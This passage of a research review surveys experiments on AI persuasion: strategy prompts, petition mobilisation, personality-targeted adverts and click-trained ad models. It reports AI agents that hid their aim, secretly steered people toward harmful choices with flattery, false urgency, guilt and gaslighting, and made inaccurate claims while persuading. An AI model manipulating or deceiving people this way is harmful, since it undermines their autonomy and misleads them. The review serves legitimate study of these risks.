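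Memorization is a problem here too. Some famous findings, such as the claim that standing in a powerful pose changes people's hormones, have failed to replicate, and these failures have been widely discussed. A model can identify them if its training data includes that discussion. A fair test would use replications published after the model's training data ended, with enough successes and failures that a model could not score well by always giving the same answer.

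### From knowing a finding to using it

In the example of the cancer charity's pledge, knowing about social proof means being able to explain the principle and describe some of the evidence. Predicting its effect means forecasting how many more people would give if the message mentioned other donors. Using it means writing a line that persuades this reader, or recognising that the reader dislikes being told what others do and leaving the line out. A model could be good at one of these and poor at the others. Many human fundraisers know from experience what to write but could not name the principle or estimate its effect.

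Two experiments with small models show that a model can have information about its listener, or instructions to use a persuasion technique, without being able to use them well. *ToMAP* (2025) gave a model with 3 billion parameters an estimate of its listener's current attitude and a list of likely objections. This information brought no benefit until the researchers also trained the model by rewarding successful persuasion. It then scored 23.0 on one set of topics, compared with 12.8 for the original model and 15.6 for a trained version without the attitude estimate. In *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (2025), a version of Llama was much less persuasive when told to use flattery or repetition than when given no strategy. The listeners in both experiments were other models, which may not react to flattery or to a well-timed answer as people do.

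## Experiments that tell a model which psychological strategy to use

A fair test of psychological strategies requires human listeners. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest such test in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They had 19 models argue for 707 political positions in conversations with 76,977 UK adults, and varied the strategy each model had to follow.

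### Eight ways to argue for a policy

Each participant began by rating a policy from 0 to 100. One policy was that the UK should reach net zero carbon emissions by 2050, even if food, fuel and housing became more expensive. The participant then chatted with a model instructed to win support for the policy without revealing this aim. The chat could last two to ten turns, and averaged seven turns and nine minutes. A control group instead chatted with a model about something non-political, such as pets or working from home. Everyone then rated the policy again.

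The researchers gave each persuading model one of eight prompts at random. The basic prompt only asked the model to be as persuasive as it could, and the others described strategies from research on persuasion. The table shows how much more or less persuasive each prompt was than the basic one, averaged over the experiments. The last column gives the average number of checkable factual claims per conversation in the third experiment, which used only leading commercial models.

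| Prompt | Instruction to the model | Compared with the basic prompt (pp) | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Lead with new facts, studies and expert opinion | +2.29 | 21.8 |
| Combined | Choose freely among all the other strategies | +1.37 | 12.4 |
| Debate | Argue like a professional advocate, with many kinds of reason, and rebut objections | +1.26 | 12.8 |
| Norms | Show that other people, especially similar people, already agree | +0.04 | 12.0 |
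| Basic | Be as persuasive as you can | 0 | 4.3 |
| Storytelling | Tell a vivid story about someone's experience | −0.02 | 6.9 |
| Moral reframing | Find out what the participant values and present the policy as serving it | −0.78 | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing | Ask open questions, listen and sympathise, and only then argue | −1.53 | 2.4 |

Models raised support by 8.34 percentage points with the basic prompt, which named no strategy, and by 10.60 points with the information prompt, which was the most effective. The basic prompt therefore achieved almost four-fifths of the best prompt's effect.

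The norms prompt, which is the closest to social proof and whose sources include Cialdini's work, made no detectable difference. Moral reframing, such as telling a patriotic listener that clean energy would make the country more independent, did worse than having no strategy. Deep canvassing also did worse than having no strategy, although human canvassers had used it to reduce prejudice against transgender people in a field experiment by the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla.

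These techniques may still work well when people use them. Hackenburg and colleagues limit their conclusion to the techniques as the models carried them out, and suggest that participants may see an AI as less empathetic than a person. The prompts may also have weakened some strategies. The storytelling prompt instructed models to describe someone they had recently spoken to online, whom a model would have to invent. The deep canvassing prompt instructed models to withhold arguments until they understood the participant's views, but participants could leave after two turns, so some may have left before the model made any arguments.

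The effects of the weaker strategies also varied from one set of conversations to another. Deep canvassing reduced persuasion by about 0.7 points in one set and 3.5 in another, while storytelling ranged from a gain of about 0.8 points to a loss of about 0.8. The information prompt was more persuasive than the basic prompt in every set, by between 1.4 and 2.8 points.

The information prompt also draws on psychology, including the Elaboration Likelihood Model, Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's theory of when people weigh a message's arguments and when they rely on surface cues. The experiment therefore compared several ideas from persuasion research, and supplying facts was the most successful.

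### Instructions and knowledge

A model in this experiment had the same training whichever strategy prompt it received. Comparing the prompts therefore measures the value of an instruction:

value of an instruction = effect when told to use the strategy − effect when told only to persuade

Measuring dependence, by contrast, requires comparing models with different training under the same prompt. Suppose a model raises support by 8 points whether or not its prompt mentions social norms, so the value of the instruction is zero. An otherwise identical model trained without the psychological literature might also raise support by 8 points, or it might raise support by only 5 if the first model was using what it had learned about norms from that literature even without the instruction. An experiment that varies only the prompt cannot distinguish these cases.

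Models often use persuasion techniques when nobody has asked them to. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) simulated conversations between five models and users who wanted information or advice on subjects such as marketing, politics and mental health. Another model checked the replies for 40 known techniques and found at least one of them in 7,654 of the 7,657 replies. In one example, a student with depression asks for help and the model mentions that over 20 million American adults have had a major depressive episode. The researchers class this as social proof.

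That count partly reflects a broad definition of technique. The most common technique, the logical appeal, appeared in 68.9% of replies, but good advice on almost any subject gives reasons. People answering the same questions on Reddit used at least one technique in 63.4% of their replies. Because the users were simulated, the study doesn't show that the techniques changed anyone's mind. It does show that models use these techniques even without a strategy prompt, so a model without one is a poor control for testing their effect.

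A gain from a strategy prompt is also ambiguous, because the prompt may supply knowledge the model lacked. The deep canvassing prompt, for example, tells the model to ask open-ended questions, repeat back what it has heard and gently challenge inconsistencies. A model that had never read about deep canvassing could follow much of this, just as O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could use dangerous material supplied in a prompt. A better result would then show that the model can follow a description of the technique, but it would be weak evidence of what the model learned in pretraining.

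### Post-training and model size

Hackenburg and colleagues also gave two sizes of Llama extra training in persuasion, using two methods. One, supervised fine-tuning, trained Llama to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. This added only 0.26 points, which could be due to chance.

The other method used a reward model, a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift the participant's opinion. At each turn Llama wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the participant saw the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.32 points, about as much as the information prompt. The smaller, 8-billion-parameter Llama rose from 5.9 points to 9.0, which made it about as persuasive as the much larger GPT-4o of August 2024.

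The reward model helped commercial models much less, adding 0.63 points on average. The researchers suggest that these models' candidate replies may have been too similar for the choice between them to matter much.

The reward model learned from records of which replies had worked, without any theory of why. Its success shows that a model can become more persuasive without more training on psychology. But Llama and GPT-4o had already gone through ordinary pretraining, and the psychological literature may have helped Llama write good candidate replies or GPT-4o recognise them.

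The failure of imitation is harder to interpret, because imitating persuasive arguments helped in the study by Dalmiere and colleagues. The two studies used different models, texts and training methods, and it is unclear which of these differences explains the conflicting results.

Among the open models that the team had trained for conversation in the same way, larger ones were more persuasive, with a gain of 1.83 points for each tenfold increase in pretraining compute. Larger models usually retain more of their training text, including psychology, so part of this gain could depend on psychological research. But they also write better and retain more information about subjects such as energy or housing, and the experiment does not separate these advantages.

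Among commercial models, size had no clear effect. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, though the researchers estimate that both used the same amount of computing in pretraining. They attribute the difference to post-training by OpenAI, which has not published the details. They estimate that even a hundredfold increase in computing would add only 3.19 points. Tailoring the conversation to the participant added 0.43 points.

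### More facts and more errors

Prompts that led to more factual claims tended to be more persuasive. Across the eight prompts, the correlation between fact density and persuasion was 0.77, and each extra claim was associated with a gain of 0.30 points. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation under the information prompt and fewer than 10 under the other prompts. The reward model also increased the number of claims, especially in the Llama models, where it had increased persuasion most.

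The correlation is imprecise because it rests on only eight prompts, and its 95% interval runs from 0.09 to 0.99. There are also exceptions, such as the norms prompt in the third experiment, which produced almost as many claims as the debate prompt but was about two points less persuasive. Perhaps a claim that other people support a policy can be checked but gives a listener less reason to agree. The researchers randomly assigned prompts, not numbers of facts, so other features of the prompts could explain part of the pattern.

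Conversation gives a model more room for facts and lets it respond to objections. A chat with GPT-4o was 2.9 points more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, and the gap was 3.6 points for GPT-4.5. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of GPT-4o's conversations remained.

The researchers checked the claims with a version of GPT-4o that could search the web. Its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample of messages. Overall it rated 81% of claims as accurate, but accuracy fell under the information prompt. Claims by the March 2025 GPT-4o were accurate 62% of the time under that prompt, compared with 78% under the others. In one experiment GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56%. The reward model made Llama more persuasive and slightly less accurate.

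The researchers then estimated that combining the most persuasive model, prompt, training and personal information had an effect of 15.9 points on average, and 26.1 points among people who had initially disagreed with the policy. About 30% of the claims in these conversations were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16% across all conditions.

The errors don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told the larger Llama to invent evidence wherever this would help, it made more inaccurate claims than under the ordinary information prompt but was not significantly more persuasive. A model that has to produce many new facts in a short time may run out of true ones.

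El-Sayed and colleagues count misrepresenting information as manipulation, so an appeal to facts that looks like rational persuasion can still be manipulative. A participant who hears 25 claims in nine minutes has little chance to check them. A model can therefore mislead people on a large scale without using fear, flattery or any other technique that a psychologist would call manipulative.

A model can learn facts about carbon emissions or housing from news articles and government reports, without psychology journals. Its power to change political opinions may therefore depend more on general knowledge than on psychological techniques, though psychological research could still help it choose and arrange the facts.

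### From agreeing to acting

Changing an opinion is often only a step towards getting someone to donate, vote or buy. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could get people to sign real petitions. The two experiments involved 14,779 UK adults and causes such as nuclear disarmament, electoral reform and the welfare of mother pigs. To sign, participants had to enter their name and email address on a separate website and agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition. The researchers counted only those who completed every step.

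In the first experiment, a persuasive conversation raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points compared with a neutral one. Participants also gave the organisation a larger share of their bonus, by 4.9 percentage points, or about 8p. The evidence was weaker for a task in which they could click up to 100 times to raise more money. Those who had the persuasive conversation made 2.3 more clicks on average, but the difference was no longer significant when the petition on child poverty was excluded from the analysis.

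The second experiment compared eight strategies for turning sympathy into action:

| Strategy | Instruction to the model |
|---|---|
| Emotional activation | Arouse empathy and outrage with vivid images and a sense of injustice |
| Implementation intentions | Help the participant make an if–then plan that says when, where and how to act |
| Identity labelling | Describe the participant as someone who acts on their values |
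| Commitment escalation | Lead the participant from shared values to a stated intention, then a pledge |
| Anticipated regret | Have the participant imagine how they would feel if they did nothing |
| Issue information | Give new facts and expert findings about the cause |
| Impact information | Give evidence that individual actions produce results |
| Combined | Choose freely among all of these |

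Commitment escalation uses the same principle as the cancer charity's line about a promise made in April. The strategy's sources include a 1966 experiment on the foot-in-the-door technique, in which agreeing to a small request makes people more likely to agree to a larger one.

All eight strategies made people more likely to sign the petition, by an average of 19.7 percentage points. The combined prompt had the largest effect, at 23.7 points, followed by implementation intentions at 21.2 and commitment escalation at 20.6. Issue information had the smallest effect, at 16.2 points, about 4 points below the average of the other seven, although it was among the most effective strategies at increasing support for the petition.

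The models also seem to have applied the strategies recognisably. After each conversation, participants rated how strongly they had experienced the psychological effect that each strategy is meant to produce, such as anticipating regret. A strategy generally scored highest on its own intended effect. This is some evidence that models can carry out a technique described in a prompt, though it relies on participants' reports of their own reactions.

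The figures do not show how much the strategies themselves added. The second experiment compared models that each had a strategy with a control group that discussed a neutral topic such as recycling. It did not test a model with the basic prompt. The gains of 16.2 to 23.7 points therefore include the effect of being encouraged to sign at all. If a model with the basic prompt had raised signing by 18 points, for example, the best strategy would have added less than 6 points.

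### Why attitudes are not enough

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues found no evidence that the prompts and models that changed attitudes most also changed behaviour most. The correlation between effects on support and effects on signing was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. How much participants said they had learned strongly predicted the effect on support (correlations of 0.87 and 0.85) but did not predict signing.

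These correlations are based on only eight strategies, and a rough calculation puts the true correlation anywhere between about −0.6 and 0.8. The strategies also had fairly similar effects on signing, which makes any relationship harder to detect. A moderate link between attitudes and behaviour therefore remains possible. The results for issue information are better evidence that strategies affect attitudes and behaviour differently, because it did well on attitudes but worst on signing.

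A further analysis suggests a reason. The conversations changed attitudes mainly among people who did not already support the petition, but increased signing mainly among those who did. Someone who already wants fairer elections may not need more facts, but may respond to a plan for acting now. A sceptic may find the facts convincing and still not want to sign. Political scientists call changing people's attitudes persuasion and getting supporters to act mobilisation.

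An experiment that measures only attitudes can lead a campaign to choose the wrong strategy and to underestimate the value of psychological techniques. In the *Levers* study, where the outcome was opinion, asking the model for facts beat every named psychological technique. In the petition experiment, where the outcome was signing, techniques such as planning and commitment did better than facts about the issue. A charity that wants donations from its existing supporters would learn more from the petition experiment.

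The researchers paid people to take part, and people outside a paid study may not spend seven minutes talking to a chatbot about electoral reform. Signing a petition also takes little effort, so the experiments don't show whether the same strategies would persuade people to make a large purchase or change their diet.

### A hidden goal, with and without tactics

The petition experiment used techniques that organisers often use openly. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested tactics meant to deceive or pressure people into choices that were bad for them. Each of the 233 participants considered three imaginary situations, in Chinese or English. Some participants chose products such as a fitness tracker, and others decided how to handle an emotional problem such as a conflict with a close friend.

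Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones. For the fitness tracker, the harmful options were a suspicious product available only for pre-order, an expensive model with unnecessary features, and a cheap model with a costly subscription. Participants rated all four options, talked to an AI agent for at least ten turns, and then rated the options again.

All the agents ran on GPT-4o and received information about the participant's personality. A neutral agent tried to help. A manipulative agent secretly tried to steer the participant towards one of the harmful options, and had instructions to consider the person's beliefs, emotions and vulnerabilities. A third agent had the same goal and instructions, plus a list of 11 manipulation tactics from psychological and social research. These included flattery, false urgency, guilt and gaslighting (making people doubt their own judgment).

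The table shows how often participants switched to a harmful option, or from one harmful option to another.

| Agent | Product choices | Emotional choices |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% |
| Manipulative | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Manipulative, with tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

The hidden goal made a large difference, and adding the list of tactics had no detectable further effect. Sabour and colleagues suggest that the tactics may have strengthened the effect in the product choices, where ratings moved slightly further with them. But the difference between the two manipulative agents was not significant for either kind of choice, and in the emotional choices ratings moved slightly less with the tactics.

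The study was too small to rule out a useful effect. A rough calculation for the product choices gives a range from about 15 percentage points fewer harmful switches with the tactics to 11 points more. The true range is wider because each participant made three related choices. The choices were also hypothetical, so the results show stated preferences, not what people would do with their own money.

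The tactics may have made the manipulation easier to notice. In the product choices, 28.9% of participants who talked to the agent with tactics mentioned signs of a hidden motive, compared with 13.2% for the plain manipulative agent and none for the neutral one. The difference between the two manipulative agents could be due to chance, but salespeople also risk raising suspicion when a pressure tactic is too obvious.

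The plain manipulative agent may also have used many of the same tactics, even without the list. Its prompt told it to think about the participant's personality and emotions, and GPT-4o's training data probably included material on flattery and false urgency. Sabour and colleagues report the frequency of each tactic only for the agent that had the list. That agent adapted its tactics to the situation, using urgency more for products and guilt more for emotional problems.

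The much larger study by Akbulut and colleagues had a similar result. Across its nine experiments in the UK, the US and India, how often the model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict its success. So a list of tactics, or a prompt that makes a model use them more often, may add little to what the model already does when it has a goal.

### When the listener is another model

Researchers can test strategies much more cheaply by having one model try to persuade another. They can present every version of an argument to the same thousand simulated listeners without fatigue affecting the responses.

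But models respond to some strategies differently from people. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared how models and people reacted to replies that argued against an opinion. Replies that combined several kinds of appeal were more persuasive to both. Those that used logic, credibility and emotion together succeeded with people 57% of the time and with models 66% of the time. However, emotion had less effect on models than on people, and signs of credibility had more.

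This bias would distort a comparison of strategies. A charity that tested its appeals on models might choose one that quotes a professor over one that tells a patient's story, even if the story would raise more money. Post-training could add to the problem, since it makes models worse at predicting people's choices. Tests between models can help researchers find strategies worth trying, but they are weak evidence about which ones will persuade people.

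## Experiments that fit messages to a person's psychology

Psychological targeting fits each message to the recipient's inferred personality or other psychological traits, whereas a strategy prompt usually applies one technique to everyone. Targeting is the most direct way a model could use personality research, so if a model's persuasiveness depends on the psychological literature, experiments on targeting should show it.

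### From a personality test to an advert

In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) fitted adverts for a weekend in Rome to each recipient's personality. The 297 participants had already answered a 30-item questionnaire on the Big Five, the five broad traits that personality researchers most often use. The team used three: openness (curiosity and a taste for new experiences), conscientiousness (being organised and careful) and extraversion. For each participant, they picked the trait on which that person was furthest from the 50th percentile. For example, someone at the 40th percentile for openness, the 70th for extraversion and the 15th for conscientiousness counted as low in conscientiousness.

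The next step is to choose an appeal that suits the trait. For example, psychologists associate extraversion with enjoying company and excitement. Matz and colleagues left this choice to ChatGPT. They named the trait, asked for a short advert aimed at someone who scored high or low on it, and told the model not to mention personality.

For extraverts, ChatGPT wrote about nightlife until sunrise and making new friends. It also did not follow part of its instructions and invited readers to "experience the extraverted side of life". For people low in conscientiousness, it suggested sleeping in and wrote, "who cares about schedules and plans?"

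Each participant then rated a personalised advert and a generic one, and stated how much they would pay for the trip, up to $2,000. Based only on the first advert each person saw, those shown a personalised one offered $117 more on average than those shown a generic one. When the team compared each person's answers to the two adverts, the difference was $58. Personalised adverts for Nike trainers did not significantly increase ratings or the price people offered.

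### Facebook advertising and Cambridge Analytica

Psychologists were testing this method before language models could write the adverts. Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (2017), ran three advertising campaigns on Facebook that reached more than 3.5 million people. Facebook did not let advertisers select users by personality, so the team selected users who had liked pages that earlier data linked to particular traits. Adverts that matched users' extraversion or openness drew up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than adverts that did not. Purchases were rare, however. One campaign, for a beauty retailer, reached about 3.1 million people and led to 390 sales, or about one for every 8,000 people.

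In 2018 Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected that the groups in these campaigns were not truly randomized. An advertiser chooses an audience, but Facebook's software selects which people in that audience see each advert, favouring those it predicts are likely to respond. Suppose it shows the extravert advert mostly to extraverts who often buy make-up, and the introvert advert to extraverts who rarely do. The matching advert would then sell more even if its wording made no difference. Matz and her colleagues replied that this was highly unlikely to explain their results, but the design cannot rule it out.

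By then Cambridge Analytica, a British consultancy that worked for Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign, had made psychological targeting notorious. Its chief executive, Alexander Nix, had said the firm could predict the personality of every adult in the United States. Its data came from tens of millions of Facebook users, most of whom had not agreed to share it. The psychologist Michal Kosinski co-authored the Facebook study and never worked for the firm. During the scandal, he told Stanford Graduate School of Business that such targeting was effective.

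The US Federal Trade Commission concluded in 2019 that Cambridge Analytica had deceived Facebook users to collect their data. The UK Information Commissioner's Office reported in 2020 that the firm's methods were mostly well known and used commonly available technology. Its predictions were probably much less accurate for new people than for those whose data had trained the system, and some of its own staff doubted them. Neither investigation measured whether the targeting had changed anyone's vote, so the case is poor evidence for or against psychological targeting.

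### Adverts matched to personality

The Rome advert came from the last of four sets of studies by Matz and colleagues, which had 1,788 participants in total. In an earlier study, 120 people compared pairs of iPhone adverts written by GPT-3, such as one for "someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic" and another for someone "reserved and quiet". The more extraverted people were, the more they preferred the advert written for extraverts. Openness and conscientiousness also predicted preferences, but agreeableness did not. When the team repeated the study with 471 people, they told some that an AI had written the adverts and others that it had also tailored them to personality. Neither disclosure detectably changed the effect.

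The effect was less reliable on how much people said they would pay. In one study, participants saw four iPhone adverts and stated how much they would pay for the phone in each. A person one standard deviation more extraverted (roughly the difference between average and the top sixth) offered about $33 more for the phone in the advert aimed at extraverts. In a stricter, preregistered study, each person saw only one iPhone advert. Matching adverts still got better ratings but had no detectable effect on the amount people would pay.

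Across all the studies, 30 of 33 effects were in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant. However, ChatGPT had trouble with more than one trait at a time. When given a full personality profile, it wrote separate sentences for openness, extraversion and conscientiousness instead of combining them into a single appeal.

A model can also help choose among existing adverts. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, had a language model score ten real political adverts for how well they would appeal to open-minded people. In two studies, with 440 and 804 participants, people found an advert more persuasive when its score was closer to their own openness.

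### Political messages, debates and donation appeals

The largest test of static messages found no benefit from fitting them to the recipient. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, asked 8,587 Americans for ten facts about themselves, such as their age, religion, education and party. GPT-4 then wrote 200-word political messages. Some used between one and nine of the recipient's real details, some used wrong details, and some used none. The table shows how much each kind of message moved support for a policy position, compared with no message.

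| Issue | No details (pp) | Correct details (pp) | Wrong details (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.37 | 8.02 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.94 | 7.29 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 8.37 | 5.62 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 1.07 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Weighted average | 6.20 | 4.83 | 3.12 |

The generic message was significantly more persuasive than the correctly targeted one on China and NATO. On the other issues, and on average, the difference could be due to chance. Giving GPT-4 more details made no detectable difference. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the best argument for a policy may be the same for most people, or that GPT-4 may have inaccurately represented what particular groups believe. They also suggest that post-training may have led it to treat all Democrats, for example, as holding the same typical view, which would make its messages sound like stereotypes.

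*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) added conversation to the comparison. In two experiments with 3,681 Americans in total, GPT-4 tried to change people's views on immigration or on how schools should handle controversial topics. One group read a single generic message, and a second read one that GPT-4 had tailored to their background and politics. A third had a six-turn conversation in which GPT-4 argued its case, and a fourth had a "motivational interview", a counselling method that uses questions to help people find their own reasons to change.

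The treatments generally changed attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points. The motivational interview was often the weakest and had no significant effect on immigration attitudes. Neither tailoring nor conversation was clearly better than the single generic message, although the experiments were large enough to detect differences of about 2 points. Combining the two brought no clear gain either, since GPT-4 had the participant's details in both kinds of conversation.

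An analysis of the texts found that GPT-4 changed its presentation from one condition to another but kept largely the same core arguments. This may explain the results, since tailoring that changes only the tone might add little if people respond mainly to the substance. The result for conversation conflicts with the *Levers* study, where chats were more persuasive than 200-word messages. Argyle and colleagues caution that longer conversations or other kinds of tailoring might work better than the ones they tested.

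A well-known debate experiment seemed to show that personal details make GPT-4 much more persuasive. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate either GPT-4 or another person for about ten minutes. Some opponents could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. When GPT-4 had these details, the odds that participants ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81% higher than in debates with a person who lacked them. When GPT-4 didn't have the details, the odds were 22% higher, a difference that could be due to chance.

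In the September 2026 *Author Correction*, Salvi and colleagues estimate that the odds were 49% higher when GPT-4 had the details than when it did not, with a 95% confidence interval from 3% lower to 128% higher. The experiment is therefore compatible with a large benefit or none. The original article reported a significant benefit because of a calculation error.

Caffier and colleagues also tested tailoring in their donation study. They sorted participants into 24 groups by age, gender, politics and religiosity. Each participant saw generic appeals, appeals for their own group, and appeals for a very different group. For example, an older, religious, right-leaning man would see posts for a young, non-religious, left-leaning woman.

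In the first experiment, tailored appeals did not raise significantly more than generic ones, and appeals tailored to the wrong group raised less. In the second, tailored appeals drew 13.7% of participants' bonus money, compared with 11.1% for generic appeals and 11.0% for those tailored to the wrong group. Caffier and colleagues suggest that tailoring worked better in the second experiment because the human writers were addressing people like themselves. But this cannot explain any gain for the AI-written posts, which were reused from the first experiment. Participants rated the tailored and generic AI posts as about equally persuasive in both experiments.

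### Why the results differ

The experiments gave the models different information, compared their messages with different alternatives, and measured different outcomes.

| Experiment | What the model knew | Compared with | Outcome | Did tailoring help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues, first iPhone study | One personality trait | Advert for the opposite trait | Preference between adverts | For three of four traits |
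| Matz and colleagues, Rome and trainers | One personality trait | Generic advert | Ratings and stated price | For Rome only |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | One to nine personal details | Generic message | Support for a policy | No |
| Argyle and colleagues | Background and politics | Generic message | Support for a policy | No |
| Salvi and colleagues | Six personal details | GPT-4 without the details | Agreement after a debate | Unclear |
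| Caffier and colleagues | Age, gender, politics and religiosity | Generic appeal | Share of a bonus donated | In one of two experiments |

Only Matz and colleagues gave their models a measured personality trait. The other experiments used mostly demographic and political details, so they tested personal targeting rather than psychological targeting. Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz made this objection to Hackenburg and Margetts, arguing that a null result was likely with such simple data. In their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts answer that decades of research link these details to political attitudes, and that campaigns can obtain them but rarely know a voter's personality. Both points can be right, because personality might be a better guide to what persuades someone and still be of little use to a campaign that has to guess it.

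Whether targeting appears to work can depend on the comparison message. On NATO, correctly targeted messages were 4.7 percentage points more persuasive than wrongly targeted ones, but 2.8 points less persuasive than a generic message. Without the generic message, the experiment would have appeared to show that targeting works. Most of Matz and colleagues' studies compared matched messages with mismatched ones or with messages for other traits, so they cannot show whether matching helps or mismatching hurts. Comparing a targeted message with no message is even less informative, because the targeted message may persuade people for reasons unrelated to targeting.

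The choice of outcome measure matters because people can like an advert without acting on it. Matz and colleagues found stronger effects on ratings than on how much people said they would pay, and people may not buy at the price they state. Two other studies, by Hackenburg and Margetts and by Argyle and colleagues, measured support for a policy, which is closer to what a campaign tries to change. Caffier and colleagues measured real donations, though participants gave away a ten-cent bonus rather than their own savings.

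In commercial use, errors in guessing people's traits would also reduce the benefit. Suppose a matched message raises £2 more per hundred people than a generic one, and a mismatched message raises £3 less. Targeting then raises more money only if more than 60% of the guesses are right. Matz and colleagues measured traits with questionnaires, which are more accurate than guesses from likes or browsing.

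Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026), an article on later work by Teeny and Matz, reports that the common theme of the research is that personalised messages beat generic ones. That fits many of the personality studies but not the large political experiments. The *Levers* study found that tailoring added only 0.43 points, which suggests that the benefit in politics is small rather than zero.

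### Whether targeting needs personality research

If a tailored message is hardly more persuasive than a generic one, a model that had never read any personality research would lose little persuasive power by tailoring messages less well. In the *Levers* study, it could have lost at most about 0.43 points this way, and less if the tailoring relied on ordinary knowledge of people. The maximum could be higher for adverts like the one for Rome, where tailoring had a clearer effect. These estimates exclude any help psychology might give a model in writing the generic message.

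The effect of tailoring could also be larger for newer models. All the models in these experiments date from May 2025 or earlier, and a model that can combine several traits in a single appeal might benefit more from information about those traits.

The Rome advert shows a model using a psychological term. Given only the name of a trait and a score, ChatGPT wrote fitting copy about sleeping in and ignoring schedules. Its training data must have included roughly what "low conscientiousness" means, but the source could have been a blog or an online personality quiz as easily as a journal article.

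The iPhone prompts required less knowledge because they described people in everyday words such as "reserved and quiet". Psychologists derived the Big Five partly from the adjectives people use to describe one another, so ordinary language already contains much of what the traits mean.

A better test would have an ordinary model and an otherwise identical one trained without psychological research write messages for the same people, once using the technical names of their traits and once using plain descriptions. If the second model did worse only with the technical names, it would lack the vocabulary and not the skill. In their final study, Matz and colleagues used trait names in the prompts for messages about Rome and plain descriptions in those for messages about trainers, so the effect of the wording cannot be separated from that of the product.

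They also suggest that matching worked best for openness and extraversion because these traits are the easiest to observe and so may appear more often in training data. Researchers could check this by counting how often each trait appears in an open corpus, as Ye and colleagues did for factual knowledge. Even a strong link between how often a trait appears and how well matching works would not show that journals mattered, because the count would also include stories about sociable people.

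Agreeableness shows how a model can fail to use relevant research. Psychologists associate the trait with altruism and harmony in relationships, but none of the AI-written messages mentioned either. The model may not have learned this link, or it may have learned it but not applied it. The failure may also have nothing to do with the model, since agreeable people tend to be easier to persuade whatever the message.

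## Models that learn to influence from feedback

Without reading any research, an advertiser could find out whether agreeable people respond to altruism and harmony by testing adverts with and without these themes and training the model on the results. This kind of training needs only varied messages and a record of how people respond to each, such as clicks, ratings or purchases.

### A worked example

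Suppose the cancer charity emails 10,000 supporters. Half receive message A, which reminds them of their pledge, and half receive message B, which explains what £20 pays for. Message A gets 150 clicks (3%) and message B gets 200 (4%). The 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

The charity collects many such pairs and trains a reward model on them. The reward model gives each message a score, and the gap between two scores predicts which message will win:

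chance that B beats A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of B − score of A))

If B scores 0.4 and A scores 0, the predicted chance that B wins is about 60%. Training adjusts the scores to give higher probabilities to the messages that won.

The charity then trains the writing model to produce messages with high scores. A penalty limits how far the model moves from its original style, because the reward model is reliable only for messages like those it was trained on. Suppose the writing model at first produces messages like A as often as messages like B. The best trade-off between score and penalty multiplies the odds of writing B by e^(0.4 ÷ p), where p is the strength of the penalty. If p is 0.2, the odds rise from 1:1 to about 7.4:1, so 88% of messages now resemble B. The average click-through rate rises from 3.5% to almost 3.9%. The charity can then test new variations on B and repeat the process.

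The charity doesn't need to find out why B won. The training works the same way whether supporters liked the concrete sum, disliked the reminder, or preferred the shorter message.

### Meta's advertising-text experiment

Researchers have trained advertising models on click data for years. The survey *Natural Language Generation for Advertising* (2023) describes a 2020 project that trained a model to turn weaker adverts into stronger ones. The model learned from pairs of adverts in the same group whose click-through rates differed by more than 10%.

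Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, report a much larger test at Meta, Facebook's owner. Their model, AdLlama, suggests variations on an advertiser's own text. The advertiser can use, edit or ignore the suggestions, and can run up to five versions.

The training signal came from adverts written by people. Many advertisers had tested several texts with the same image and the same target audience. Meta turned these tests into about 7 million pairs of texts and marked the one with the higher click-through rate in each pair. The reward model picked the winner in about 57% of pairs it had not trained on, compared with 50% for guessing.

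For ten weeks in early 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 US advertisers either AdLlama or a comparison model, both built from the same small version of Llama 2. The comparison model was trained to imitate adverts that contractors or a larger model had rewritten following instructions such as "make actionable" and "pose as a question". AdLlama had the same training and was then trained on clicks.

Click-through rates were roughly 3.3% for advertisers with AdLlama and 3.1% for those without it, a relative increase of 6.7%. The 95% confidence interval for this increase runs from about 0.7% to 13%, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Without adjusting for the advertisers' past performance, the rates were 3.44% with AdLlama and 3.04% without it.

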